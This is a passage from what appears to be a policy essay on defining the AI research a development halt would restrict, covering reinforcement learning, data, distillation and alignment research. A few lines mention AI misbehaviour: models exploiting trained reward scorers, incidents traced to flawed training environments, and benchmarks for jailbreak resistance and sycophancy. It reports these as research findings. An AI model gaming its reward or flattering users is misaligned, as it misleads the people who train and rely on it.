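| 3 | 0.75 | 0.58 | −1.73 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | none |

A rare success counts for more than a common one. If every answer is wrong, all the scores are zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

### From a mathematics paper to DeepSeek-R1

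GRPO's first results were useful but modest. It raised the 7-billion-parameter model from 82.9% to 88.2% on school arithmetic problems and from 46.8% to 51.7% on competition problems. It also improved the model's scores on tests that the reinforcement learning did not cover.

If the model went through its 144,000 questions once and every answer reached the maximum length, the run used about 7 × 10^20 FLOP, less than a tenth of the draft treaty's monitoring threshold. Each token takes about ten operations per weight: two to generate it, two to compare the model with its earlier version, and six to train on it.

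Less than a year later, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) described how the company applied GRPO to DeepSeek-V3. The engineers replaced the 2024 paper's trained scoring model with fixed rules that rewarded a correct final answer and the right format. They did this because they had found that models learn to exploit trained scorers during large-scale training. Over 10,400 training steps, the new model, R1-Zero, improved from 15.6% to 77.9% on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition. Taking the most common of several answers raised its score to 86.7%. Its answers also grew much longer during training, although nobody had shown it how to reason at length.

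DeepSeek puts the cost of R1-Zero at $202,000 and the total for R1, the more polished version it released, at $294,000. These figures leave out earlier experiments on a smaller model. Each training step used 512 answers with a maximum length, so R1-Zero's training took at most about 8 × 10^22 FLOP, or 2% of the compute used to pre-train DeepSeek-V3. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* cites a much higher estimate for R1, 6 × 10^23 FLOP, but that estimate assumes about 2 trillion tokens, nearly ten times the most that R1-Zero's published settings allow. R1's later stages are unlikely to make up the difference, because they took less than half as many chip-hours as R1-Zero.

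As with the transformer, a ceiling at the monitoring threshold would have covered the impressive demonstration and missed the invention.

### Measuring the gains

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) seems to be the first systematic attempt to express such methods as compute-equivalent gains. Using results from other people's papers, Davidson, Denain and colleagues found that most of the methods had a gain above 5x and some exceeded 20x. The table gives five examples, with the one-time compute each required as a share of the model's original training compute.

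| Method | What it does | Gain on the best test | One-time cost | Cost per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toolformer | Fine-tunes a model to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools | Over 20x | 0.1% | 1x |
| Chain of thought | Asks the model to reason step by step | Over 9x | None | 10x |
| Few-shot prompting | Puts a few solved examples in the prompt | Over 26x | None | 5x to 50x |
| LATS agent | Runs the model as an agent that can learn from its mistakes | Over 10x | None | 80x |
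| Verification | Rates 100 answers and submits the best | Over 26x | 0.05% | 200x |

Davidson and colleagues have little confidence in any single figure. Most of the figures are lower bounds, and many apply to one narrow skill. For example, training a model to follow instructions produced a gain of more than 3,900x on tests of following instructions but none on many other language tests. It is also unclear how the gains combine, or how they change as models grow.

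Reasoning models have broader gains. In August 2025, Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* found essentially no improvement on only about a tenth of the benchmarks with suitable data. It estimated that GPT-4o would have needed about 9 times its training compute to match o1, its likely successor, on a test of graduate-level science. The central estimate for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet over Claude 3.5 Sonnet was about 10 times, with a range of 1 to 100 times. Reasoning training probably added less than 20% to the compute of the models studied.

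In the Claude comparison, about half the gain came from training and half from longer thinking. But the two are hard to separate, because the newer Claude model wrote two to three times as many tokens as the older one even with its extended thinking turned off. A regulator who tested a training method without limiting answer length would also measure the effect of extra inference.

Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* used OpenAI's published charts to compare the gains from inference compute and reinforcement learning compute. A 100-fold increase in inference compute typically brought the same improvement as a 10,000-fold increase in reinforcement learning compute. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that this comparison relies on slopes read from a few points on charts with no numbers on the compute axis, and that better algorithms have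 probably improved the returns since then.

Larger experiments support the point about algorithms. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) reports more than 400,000 chip-hours of tests. Early results from a 100,000-chip-hour run predicted its final results well, which would help a regulator avoid large tests. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) found such forecasts highly reliable in mathematics up to twice the compute already used, but less reliable in coding and planning.

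In the 2025 experiments, different methods also leveled off at different scores, which is a problem for an effect test. If an old method levels off at 60% on a benchmark and a new one reaches 70%, no amount of extra reinforcement learning with the old method would match the new one. The compute-equivalent gain is then infinite, even though the improvement might be modest.

### New ability or latent ability

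Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning gives a model new abilities or only makes it use the ones it acquired in pre-training. The usual test is pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k tries. If training creates new ability, the trained model should still beat the base model when both get many tries.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found the opposite. They compared pre-trained models of 7 to 32 billion parameters with versions trained further with reinforcement learning, using problems in mathematics, programming and image interpretation. The further-trained versions solved more problems when given one try at each, but the original models caught up and then overtook them when given tens or hundreds of tries. On one mathematics benchmark, the original 32-billion-parameter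 model solved about 9% more of the problems at 128 tries.

Lucky guesses could explain such a result, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems in a set of school arithmetic questions. The original model had solved 25 of these problems, 24 of them with at least one valid chain of reasoning. The GRPO paper had already reported a similar pattern, in which training improved the majority vote but not pass@k. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) cites a finding that starting a model's answer with a cue such as "Alright" recovered much of the gain from reinforcement learning without that training.

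*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) disagrees, citing experiments in which pass@k rose substantially after training. It argues that a model can master small steps separately and then combine them into solutions it could not produce before. For example, if a problem takes ten steps and the model gets each one right half the time, it will solve the whole problem about once in 1,000 tries, so a group of 16 answers will almost always contain no success to learn from. But if training on easier problems raises its accuracy on each step to 90%, it will solve the hard problem about 35% of the time. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) also argues that training can take a model beyond its base, if the problems come in a suitable order.

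According to Epoch AI's reply to Ord, scaling up reinforcement learning has let models do tasks they could not have done before with any amount of inference compute, including many of those METR uses to test AI agents. It does this largely by teaching models to make good use of longer outputs.

Yue and colleagues' result is convincing for the models they tested, but they acknowledge that more training, or training on tasks with many rounds of interaction, might produce new abilities. Companies have since scaled up both. The ten-step example also suggests that the two sides disagree partly over what "ability" means, since whether a model that succeeds once in 1,000 tries has the ability depends on the definition.

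An effect test doesn't avoid this question, because its result depends on the number of tries. The reinforcement learning in Yue and colleagues' study advanced capability when the model had one try per problem, but had a gain below 1 when it had 128. A sensible rule would fix the inference compute per problem at what a typical user would pay for. This would count most reinforcement learning as capability-advancing, which seems right for a halt, since someone who needs a working program gains little from one correct answer among 127 wrong ones. The exception is a user who can check answers automatically, for example with unit tests, and so can find the correct one without reinforcement learning.

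### One loop, many purposes

Reinforcement learning is hard to put on a list of restricted topics because developers use the same algorithm for very different purposes. R1-Zero tended to mix English and Chinese in its reasoning, so when engineers trained R1, they added a reward equal to the share of words in the right language. This made the reasoning easier to read but slightly lowered performance on a coding test. They also used reinforcement learning to make R1 more helpful and less harmful. Restricting the algorithm would restrict all of this work. Exempting product features would narrow the restriction, but it would also let a company do general research through those features.

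A whitelist has the opposite problem. Once inspectors approve GRPO, a company can apply it to any set of tasks, and new tasks may matter more than a new algorithm. 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) reports that Anthropic has thousands of training environments, each with tasks and a way of scoring them, and that flawed environments contributed to some recent incidents involving AI models. An inspector who checked only the algorithm would miss that danger and most of the progress. Even the recipe that came out of the 400,000 chip-hours of tests only combined existing methods.

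Case-by-case review has an advantage here because a reviewer can read the scoring code and see whether the model is rewarded for writing in one language or for solving hard mathematics. But, as with the hypothetical chemistry project, only tests on other subjects would show whether the training had also improved general skills.

### When a prompt is research

Inference-time methods are even harder to classify. *DeepSeek-R1* gives "Let's think step by step" as an example of a prompt that substantially improves a model's performance. A student who types this is clearly using the model. A team that tests 5,000 prompts on a benchmark and publishes the best one is doing research, although anyone can type the result. A test based on effect would restrict "Let's think step by step", since Davidson and colleagues put the gain from step-by-step reasoning at more than 9x.

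Tool software raises the same question. A programmer at a bank might connect a model to the account database and have it read the error message and try again whenever a query fails. The program is an ordinary product, but the same retry loop would help with almost any task. Clause (a) of the draft treaty's Article VIII would cover neither the prompt nor the bank's program, because it restricts only training methods.

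Some projects combine training with prompting. *Beyond Repeated Sampling* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to train a small model to suggest concepts, which software adds to the prompts of a separate model that answers the questions. The answering model's weights never change, and the finished system needs essentially no extra inference compute. During training, however, the answering model wrote 1,024 answers per problem at each step, and generating and judging answers took about 94% of the time. A compute ceiling that counted only the updates to the small model would leave out nearly all the compute this research used.

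Westover and Sheffield accept that a compute-based definition will misclassify some work that uses little compute, and treat such work as negligible. This is reasonable for dividing up a large company's compute, most of which goes to large jobs. It works less well for methods like those in Davidson and colleagues' survey, where fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training and prompts needed no training. Davidson and colleagues conclude that because these methods are cheap, many more people can extend a frontier model's capabilities than could train one. This matters for an actor rule, because a license for frontier developers would cover their reinforcement learning but not their customers' prompts and agents.

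Drafters could exempt prompts and ordinary tool software, and restrict only methods that change a model's weights and automated prompt searches that use more than a set amount of compute. People would still find better prompts by hand, but a rule that also covered writing prompts by hand would treat every user as a potential researcher, and nobody could enforce it.

### What a rule on pre-training would leave open

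A rule that covered only pre-training would avoid most of these problems, and it might restrain post-training indirectly. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) found that the best performance developers achieve after post-training rises consistently with pre-training compute. If reinforcement learning only draws out abilities a model already has from pre-training, freezing pre-training would also cap what reinforcement learning can achieve.

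However, that ceiling could be far above today's models. Yue and colleagues tested six reinforcement learning algorithms, and all of them left a large gap between the trained model's score with one try and the original model's score with 256 tries. Better algorithms could close much of that gap without new pre-training.

Companies already make large gains with these methods, as the jump from GPT-4o to o3 showed. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 because OpenAI focused on scaling up post-training on a smaller model. The Decoder's *Compute scaling drives reasoning model gains but cannot last forever* reports that OpenAI trained o3 with ten times as much reasoning compute as o1, four months after o1's release.

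Such a rule would also leave post-training compute unlimited. If Ord's estimate is roughly right, companies would need enormous runs to keep improving by scale alone. A 10,000-fold increase on R1-Zero's training would take up to 8 × 10^26 FLOP, and the rule would allow it because none of it is pre-training. A cap on all training compute would prohibit that run, but companies could still look for algorithms that get more from each operation. Epoch AI points out that the recipe from the 2025 experiments gained more than twice as much as GRPO from each tenfold increase in compute, on comparable tests.

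## Whether data curation, synthetic data and distillation count

Developers can also get more from the same compute by changing a model's training data. They can select better text from the web, generate text with a model, or train a small model to copy a larger one's answers. Any of these can save as much compute as a new network design, although much of the work looks more like cleaning, publishing or copying than research.

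### Filtering and mixing a corpus

Most pre-training text comes from the web, and much of the web is junk. Developers typically turn it into a training corpus in five steps:

1. Software extracts the readable text from each page's code.
2. Simple rules discard spam and other obvious rubbish.
3. A program removes duplicates and near-duplicates.
4. A small classifier scores the remaining pages, and the developer keeps the best.
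5. The developer may mix in other sources, such as Wikipedia, in chosen proportions.

*DataComp-LM* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2024) measured how much these choices matter by holding everything else fixed. Participants in its benchmark choose text from a pool of 240 trillion tokens, then train a standard transformer with the same code and settings. At the largest of five scales, a model with 7 billion weights is trained on about 280 billion tokens, which takes 1.1 × 10^22 FLOP. When only the details of the classifier in step 4 changed, the model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in dozens of subjects, ranged from 35% to 44%.

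The best classifier was a very simple one based on pairs of neighboring words. Its success depended on carefully chosen good and bad examples, and human ratings of page quality helped little. The final corpus kept 3.8 trillion tokens, less than 2% of the pool. A model trained on 280 billion of those tokens scored 5 points higher on MMLU than Meta's Llama 2 7B, with a seventh of the compute.

A compute ceiling would miss most of this work. When Li and colleagues compared ten ways of selecting data, results at the smallest scale had a correlation of 0.84 with results from a 7-billion-parameter model. A run at the smallest scale takes 2 × 10^19 FLOP, 1/500 of the draft treaty's monitoring threshold.

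### How much of the progress is data

In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, Beren Millidge (2025) argues that forecasters credit algorithms for progress that came from data. The main example is Qwen3, which has practically the same design and training setup as Llama 2 but performs far better. Millidge says this is because Qwen3's developers trained it on more text and chose that text to suit the skills people test. Millidge bases this view on experience and proposes testing it by training old and new recipes on both old and new data with the same compute.

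A year later, Dwarkesh Patel and a coauthor ran an experiment of this kind for *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Patel and Han, 2026). They took one public model recipe and one public corpus from each year from 2019 to 2025, trained small models on the combinations, and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. The table shows the compute-equivalent gains at 10^19 FLOP. The six-year figure for the recipe and corpus changes together comes from compounding the yearly one.

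| What changes between 2019 and 2025 | Gain per year | Gain over six years |
|---|---|---|
| Corpus | 1.51x | 12.0x |
| Model recipe | 1.24x | 3.7x |
| Both | 1.57x | About 15x |

The two separate gains would multiply to 44x, but the combined gain is only about 15x, so data's share depends on which change is counted first. Assuming both separate gains are measured from the 2019 baseline, data accounts for about 92% of the combined gain on a logarithmic scale if the corpus changes first, and about 52% if the recipe changes first. In either order, a definition that covered only algorithms would have missed at least half of the progress in this experiment.

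However, the experiment explains less than half of the progress that others have estimated. At threefold a year, six years of progress would come to 729x, and 15x is about two-fifths of that on a logarithmic scale. Patel and Han point out that their models were too small to show gains that depend on scale. They also think the main contribution of new model recipes was to make very large training runs possible, which a test at fixed compute can't measure. Strict filtering may help large models less, because they have room for mediocre text and, without it, would have to train on the same good pages dozens of times.

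*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* seems to point the other way, since it puts the gain from better data at 3x or less. But its reconstruction starts before the transformer, while Patel and Han start from GPT-2, which was already a transformer. Data could easily have been the larger factor after 2019 even if it was the smaller one over the whole period. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* concludes that data and scale both matter, and that it isn't clear whether either explanation fits the numbers.

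Patel and Han's results also show how much an effect test for data would depend on the benchmarks. Models trained on the Pile, which mixes web pages with scientific papers, computer code, legal opinions and patents, scored much lower than models trained on the older OpenWebText, which contains only pages that Reddit users had linked to and voted for. The benchmarks are mostly multiple-choice questions in ordinary English, so the code and patents were of little use. A regulator using these benchmarks would have classed the Pile as a step backward, while one using programming tests might well have restricted it.

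### Data work that nobody calls research

Article VIII of the draft treaty restricts research on training methods, but a corpus is not a method, and publishing one may involve no research. If a national library scans a million books and puts the text online, it gives every developer better training data, though its staff may never have trained a model. The earlier version of the treaty did list data selection and generation among the methods it covered. Scher argues that a lasting halt would have to address data as well as compute and algorithms. He suggests that inspectors review training data for "prohibited data improvements", but does not say which improvements would be prohibited.

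Cleaning data is also part of almost every applied project. A hospital that merges two sets of patient records has to remove duplicates, and it can use the same software that removes duplicate web pages. Li and colleagues tried PageRank as one of their filters. Search engines use PageRank to rank pages by the links that lead to them, so a rule that restricted methods for finding good pages would restrict web search.

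Some of the most valuable data comes from people who know little about machine learning. Millidge describes companies paying doctors and other experts to write questions, answers and step-by-step reasoning. He says two firms that arrange this work, Scale AI and Surge AI, each have yearly revenue of about $1 billion. A physician who writes 200 hard diagnostic questions for such a firm is, by ordinary standards, doing medical writing. An actor rule that licensed only the developer would not cover the physician or the firm.

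Exempting data by subject doesn't work well either. Suppose a legal publisher commissions 50,000 worked arguments, each setting out the facts, finding the relevant rule, considering objections and reaching a conclusion. A model trained on them may get better at arguing about tax law, and also at any task that requires keeping track of a long chain of reasoning. The Pile's poor results suggest that such transfer is weak in small models. But DeepSeek's 2024 mathematics model improved on tests that its reinforcement learning had not covered, so it can't be assumed that specialized data improves only the skill it covers.

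### Training on text that a model wrote

Synthetic data is training material that a model generates. To produce mathematics problems, a developer might proceed as follows:

1. The developer gives a model some existing problems and asks for variations.
2. The model writes several solutions to each new problem.
3. A checker tests the solutions, and software discards the wrong ones.
4. Software removes near-duplicates and problems that are too easy.
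5. The developer adds the rest to a training set.

Models can also rewrite existing text. In *Rephrasing the Web*, Maini, Seto and colleagues (2024) used a model to rephrase noisy web pages in other styles, such as an encyclopedia article or a list of questions and answers. They trained new models on a mixture of the original and rewritten pages. With the same pre-training compute, accuracy rose by more than 2% on average across 13 question-answering tasks, and training reached a given quality about three times as fast. That speedup excludes the compute used for rewriting.

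Synthetic data can sometimes improve even the best model because of the checker in step 3. Suppose a model solves a certain kind of problem once in ten tries. If software keeps only the correct solutions and the model trains on them, it may solve such problems more often, even without a stronger model to copy. GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, does much the same with rewards. A law that restricted reinforcement learning but exempted data generation would therefore let a company do nearly the same work under the exemption.

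It is less clear how far synthetic text can extend a pre-training corpus. Patel and Han did not test this, but they warn that pre-training progress could stall if the gains from synthetic text are limited, because developers can refilter the same web data only so many times.

### Distillation and the uncounted teacher

In distillation, the small model is called the student and the larger one the teacher. The 2015 method relied on the teacher's probabilities, but customers of a commercial model usually see only its text. A developer therefore sends the teacher a large set of prompts, collects the answers and any visible reasoning, discards bad answers and fine-tunes the student on the rest.

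DeepSeek distilled its reasoning model, R1, by fine-tuning several smaller open models on about 800,000 examples, most of them worked solutions to problems. One student, a Qwen model with 32 billion weights, scored 72.6% on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition. DeepSeek also trained the same base model without a teacher, using more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning, and that version scored only 47.0%. Even if the examples averaged 10,000 tokens and training passed over them three times, fine-tuning the 32-billion-weight student would have taken about 4.6 × 10^21 FLOP, less than half the treaty's monitoring threshold.

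But R1 scored 79.8%, so the student came close to an existing model without passing it. Epoch AI makes the more general point that if the largest training run so far used 10^25 FLOP, distillation can make the resulting model's capabilities cheaper to reproduce, but it doesn't let another 10^25 FLOP run reach a higher level. A definition therefore has to specify whether it is about the best model anyone can build or the cheapest way to reach a given level.

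The measured gain from distillation depends heavily on whether a regulator counts the teacher's training compute. Epoch AI's example is DistilBERT, an early student model that kept 97% of the performance of its teacher, BERT, with 3% as much training compute. The gain is about 33x if the regulator counts only the student's compute, but slightly below 1x if it counts both, because the total is 103% of BERT's compute. If ten such students share the teacher, each one's share of the total is 13% of the teacher's compute, and the gain is nearly 8x.

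Distillation would rarely bring the large rise in capability that clause (a) of Article VIII restricts. Whether it counts as a large reduction in compute depends on how the compute is counted, which the draft doesn't settle.

For a halt, it seems more sensible not to count the teacher's training compute, because it has already been used. Suppose a company trained a model with 10^25 FLOP before the treaty took effect. The model could keep running, but nobody could train another like it. At DistilBERT's ratio, training a student would take 3 × 10^23 FLOP, which is below the cap. People could then lawfully build models that they could not have built from scratch under the cap, and these would run on fewer chips than the teacher. That wouldn't matter much to a government that only wanted to stop the frontier from advancing, but it would matter to one that wanted to limit who has dangerous capabilities.

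### The disputes of 2026

Governments have begun to define distillation, but for a different purpose. Rowe (2026) reports in *Anthropic Alleges DeepSeek, MiniMax Trained Models With Claude* that in February 2026 Anthropic alleged that Chinese competitors had conducted more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That is 20 times the number of examples DeepSeek used to train its own student models. The Next Web's *White House accuses China of industrial-scale AI model distillation* names Moonshot AI as the third company accused and reports that OpenAI made a similar charge against DeepSeek the same month.

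In July a White House official alleged that Moonshot had covertly distilled Anthropic's Fable to build its Kimi K3 model (Johnson, 2026, *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic’s Fable*). Beijing accused American companies in turn (Deccan Chronicle, 2026, *Beijing Accuses US AI Firms of Training Models on Chinese Examples*). In September OpenAI also accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*).

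The dispute is mostly about cheaper access. According to ASIS International's summary, a White House memo of April 2026 warned that distillation lets foreign companies release products that seem comparable on select benchmarks at a fraction of the cost.

The most detailed legal definition is in the *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026*, a bill before the U.S. House of Representatives, which defines a "model extraction attack" as the unauthorized extraction of a closed model's capabilities to "replicate, develop, train, or improve another AI model". The querying must also get around access controls, use fraudulent credentials, or violate terms that specifically forbid training on the outputs. Officials may infer the purpose of the querying from signs such as the volume of queries or the coordinated use of many accounts. Training that complies with the owner's terms is never an attack,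 and the bill calls it a legitimate research method.

Whether distillation counts as an attack can depend on a private contract. OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use outputs to build competing models, while DeepSeek released R1 under a license that expressly allows distillation. In *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill Before It Becomes Law*, Maldonado (2026) objects that such terms vary between companies, change often and forbid some harmless conduct. Maldonado would define the offense as deliberate account fraud combined with systematic extraction, so distillation would not be an offense in itself.

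That is good advice for a law against theft, but neither version would help a halt, because a student model trained with the owner's permission is just as capable as one trained through 24,000 fake accounts, and a company that distills its own model always has permission.

### Wording by dataset, by training or by source model

A halt could restrict datasets themselves, for example by requiring approval to publish any corpus above a certain size that is suitable for training general-purpose models. Publishers could easily measure size, but size is a poor guide to importance. The 240-trillion-token pool is mostly junk, while DeepSeek's 800,000 examples would fit on a memory stick. A threshold low enough to cover DeepSeek's examples would also cover most libraries and newspapers.

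If the rule instead restricted only the use of data to train general-purpose models, hospitals could go on cleaning their records and physicians could go on writing questions. The draft treaty already provides a way to check this use, since developers must submit their data before any run above 10^22 FLOP. Allowing only data from before the treaty would still leave room for capability gains, because all of Li and colleagues' pool dates from before 2023 and a better filter still raised scores by 9 points. The rule would have to limit training to approved corpora in fixed proportions, with exceptions for models that need recent facts. It would also have to apply well below 10^22 FLOP to cover fine-tuning like DeepSeek's.

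The third option is to restrict training by the source of the data. The law could forbid anyone to train a general-purpose model on text they know came from a model above a set level of compute or capability, even if that model's owner consents. This would cover distillation and much synthetic data, and researchers could tell in advance whether it applied to them. A company can also adopt such a rule for itself. According to *ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful* (Stan, 2026), the company barred its researchers from distilling rivals' models and accepted slower progress as a result.

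The words "they know" are necessary because the web now contains a lot of model-written text, and without those words any new crawl would be illegal. The restriction would also have to pass from the teacher model to the student model. Otherwise a developer could distill a restricted model into a small one below the threshold, then lawfully train any number of other models on the small one's answers.

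## Whether alignment research can be exempted

A ban on training with a stronger model's text would also stop some safety work, because researchers often use one model's judgments to teach another to behave well. Most supporters of a halt presumably want such alignment research to continue, but the draft treaty has no exemption for it. The history of the best-known alignment method suggests why an exemption is hard to write.

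### Learning from human feedback

Reinforcement learning needs a reward, and for many tasks nobody knows how to write one. A program can check the answer to an equation, but not whether a robot has cleaned a table properly. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, had software learn the reward from people's choices:

1. A program acts in a video game or controls a simulated robot.
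2. A person watches two clips of its behavior, each one or two seconds long, and picks the better one.
3. A second network, the reward predictor, learns to give higher scores to the kind of behavior people pick.
4. Reinforcement learning trains the program to earn high predicted scores, while the person goes on judging new clips.

If the predictor's scores over the two clips add up to R₁ and R₂, the predicted chance that a person prefers the first clip is

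P = e^R₁ / (e^R₁ + e^R₂)

If the predictor's totals for two clips are 2 and 1, the chance that the person picks the first clip is 73%. If the person picks the second, training adjusts the predictor to narrow or reverse the gap between the totals. People had to judge less than 1% of the program's behavior, and about an hour of someone's time was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip.

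Christiano and colleagues gave both a safety reason and a capability reason for developing the method. They worried that AI systems would pursue objectives that differ from human values. They also wrote that having systems learn goals that nobody can specify "could increase the reach of machine learning more broadly".

Five years later, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) applied the method to OpenAI's GPT-3. The team fine-tuned the model on sample answers written by about 40 contractors. The contractors then ranked the model's own answers, and the team trained a reward predictor on the rankings and used reinforcement learning to train the model to give answers that the predictor scored highly. The contractors preferred answers from the resulting InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion weights to those from the original GPT-3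 with 175 billion.

Some of InstructGPT's improvement over GPT-3 was plainly in safety. On tasks where the answer should use only the text supplied, its output included information missing from that text 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. But InstructGPT also followed harmful instructions, and when told to be as biased as possible, it produced more toxic text than GPT-3 models of the same size.

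The reinforcement learning for the largest InstructGPT model took about 5.2 × 10^21 FLOP, less than 2% of GPT-3's pre-training compute and about half the draft treaty's monitoring threshold. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that the method did more to make models helpful than a hundredfold increase in size. *InstructGPT, and the arrival of RLHF*, a commentary from the time, recommended the result even to people who cared only about capabilities. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback.)

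An effect test would give opposite results for InstructGPT depending on the benchmark. The gain was very large when measured by the contractors' preferences, but the first version did worse than GPT-3 on some public tests of reading comprehension and translation. The team had to mix pre-training text back into the training data to recover most of the loss. Davidson and colleagues found a similar split in their survey between instruction-following tests and other language tests.

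### Christiano's defense and the reply

In 2023 Paul Christiano defended the decision to develop reinforcement learning from human feedback. He argued that researchers can't make much progress on harder alignment problems until someone has built the basic solution and seen how it fails. He added that more ambitious proposals, such as having AI systems debate each other in front of a human judge, also need a way to learn from scarce human judgments.

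Christiano thought research on human feedback had sped up AI progress only slightly. He argued that companies could have trained models to imitate good answers and done nearly as well, and that they would have adopted human feedback anyway once it mattered commercially. Holding the research back might also have led people to underestimate their models and then catch up abruptly. Christiano guessed that his own work on human feedback and early language models from 2017 to 2020 had brought powerful AI closer by a few days.

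The main critic in the discussion cited ChatGPT, which OpenAI had released a few weeks earlier. The critic argued that human feedback was the only substantial difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3, and that ChatGPT had done as much for AI as about $10 billion of extra investment, bringing powerful AI perhaps 8 to 16 weeks closer. Christiano replied that free access, a chat format and a better underlying model explained most of ChatGPT's success, and estimated that its release had brought powerful AI one to four weeks closer.

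The critic later cited Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which behaved erratically and which outsiders believed had no such training. Others thought Microsoft had simply trained it badly. Nobody released the same model at the same time with imitation training alone, which would have settled the matter. All of these figures are guesses, but they show how hard the classification is. Well-informed people disagreed about the size of the side effect almost six years after the first paper, when the product was already in use, and an official in 2017 would have had only a paper about video games and simulated robots to judge from.

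Christiano also opposed exempting all alignment research. He argued that research on human feedback should have to show which important failure it addresses, because improving the method doesn't necessarily advance alignment.

### Three ways to draw the line

In their 2022 series of posts, Pragmatic AI Safety, Hendrycks and a coauthor took the stricter view that safety research should improve safety without raising general capability. They went through the field area by area to see where that was possible. The table gives some of their judgments.

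| Area | Goal | Expected effect on general capability |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty | Models state only what they hold to be true | Small, if researchers keep it separate from accuracy |
| Power-averseness | Models avoid gaining more power than they need | Negative |
| Adversarial robustness | Models resist inputs designed to cause mistakes | None or negative for images, but positive for some text examples written by people |
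| Anomaly detection | Software notices unfamiliar inputs or behavior | Little, since most studies leave the model unchanged |
| Transparency | People understand what happens inside a model | None so far |
| Cooperation | AI systems work well with others | Positive, if the training teaches general skill at games |

They also divided truthfulness into accuracy, calibration (confidence that matches how often the model is right) and honesty. They counted accuracy as a capability and the other two as safety. Learning people's preferences about everyday tasks failed their test, because people prefer smarter models.

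Christiano objected that unreliable or dishonest models are hard to sell, so almost any real safety improvement makes AI more valuable. Hendrycks answered that commercial value differs from general capability, by which he meant skills such as reasoning, planning and efficient learning. Hendrycks's distinction seems more useful for a halt. A halt is about what a given amount of compute can do, and higher sales alone don't change that.

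Christiano also estimated that if a tenth of researchers worked on safety and ignored side effects, they would speed up overall progress by less than 1%. That estimate may be right while everyone else is working on capabilities. If capability research were halted, exempt safety research could be the main remaining source of progress, and many displaced capability researchers would have a reason to join it.

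Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, thinks the question is badly posed. A model can be more or less aligned and more or less capable, but Ngo argues that these terms don't describe research well, because discoveries have unforeseen uses and alignment researchers disagree about which effects are good. Most machine learning research also serves narrow applications, so it is neither alignment nor capabilities research.

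Ngo would instead favor research with two traits. It focuses on a model's worst behavior, which may be very rare, rather than on average performance. It is also scientific, which for Ngo mainly means studying the cognition inside a model instead of only its outward behavior. An inspector could probably check the first trait from a research plan by seeing whether the experiments measure rare failures or average scores. InstructGPT would do poorly on the first trait because its main result is an average preference. The second trait is harder to check. Both are matters of degree, which is fine when choosing a research project but makes them awkward to use in a law with penalties.

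Others would drop the labels "alignment" and "capabilities" and judge research by its effect on each risk. Their example is scalable oversight, the supervision of AI systems on tasks that people can't easily judge. Better oversight could keep a model from learning the wrong goals from mistaken feedback, but it could also hasten misuse and arms races by making AI more profitable. This is probably the most accurate way to assess a project, but it doesn't give a legislature a rule to write into law. It suits case-by-case review, though officials would still need to decide how much of one risk to accept in exchange for reducing another.

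### Which safety tests track capability

Hendrycks later helped to measure the overlap these arguments are about. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) collected the scores of dozens of language models on 12 capability benchmarks, put each benchmark on a common scale, and used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of scores on which the models differed most. A model's value on that combination was its capability score, which captured about 71% of the variation across the benchmarks for chat models.

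They then ranked the same models by capability score and by their results on each safety benchmark, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings. A correlation of 100% means the order is the same, and −100% means it is reversed. On every safety benchmark, a higher score means safer behavior. For comparison, the correlation between capability benchmarks averaged 67.5%, and the team treated anything below 40% as low.

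| Safety benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long passages, used in oversight research | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Knowledge of everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Answers that people would prefer | 78.7% |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science, used in oversight research | 77.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Equal treatment of different groups | 33.2% |
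| Human jailbreaks | Resisting prompts that try to defeat safeguards | −31.4% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biology | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

Scores on about half of the safety benchmarks rose with capability. A company could therefore train a larger model and report the result as progress on safety, which Ren and colleagues call safetywashing. They add that work often passes as safety research because a safety team or a well-known safety researcher produced it. This relabeling is often unintentional.

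Small changes in a metric can decide the result. The Brier score, a common measure of calibration, had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, compared with 20.1% for a purer measure of calibration error. The Brier score adds the term p(1 − p) to the calibration error, where p is how often the model is right at a given level of confidence. A model that is always 60% confident and right 60% of the time is perfectly calibrated, and so is one that is always 90% confident and right 90% of the time. But the added term is 0.24 for the first model and 0.09 for the second. Because a lower Brier score is better, the more accurate model looks better calibrated.

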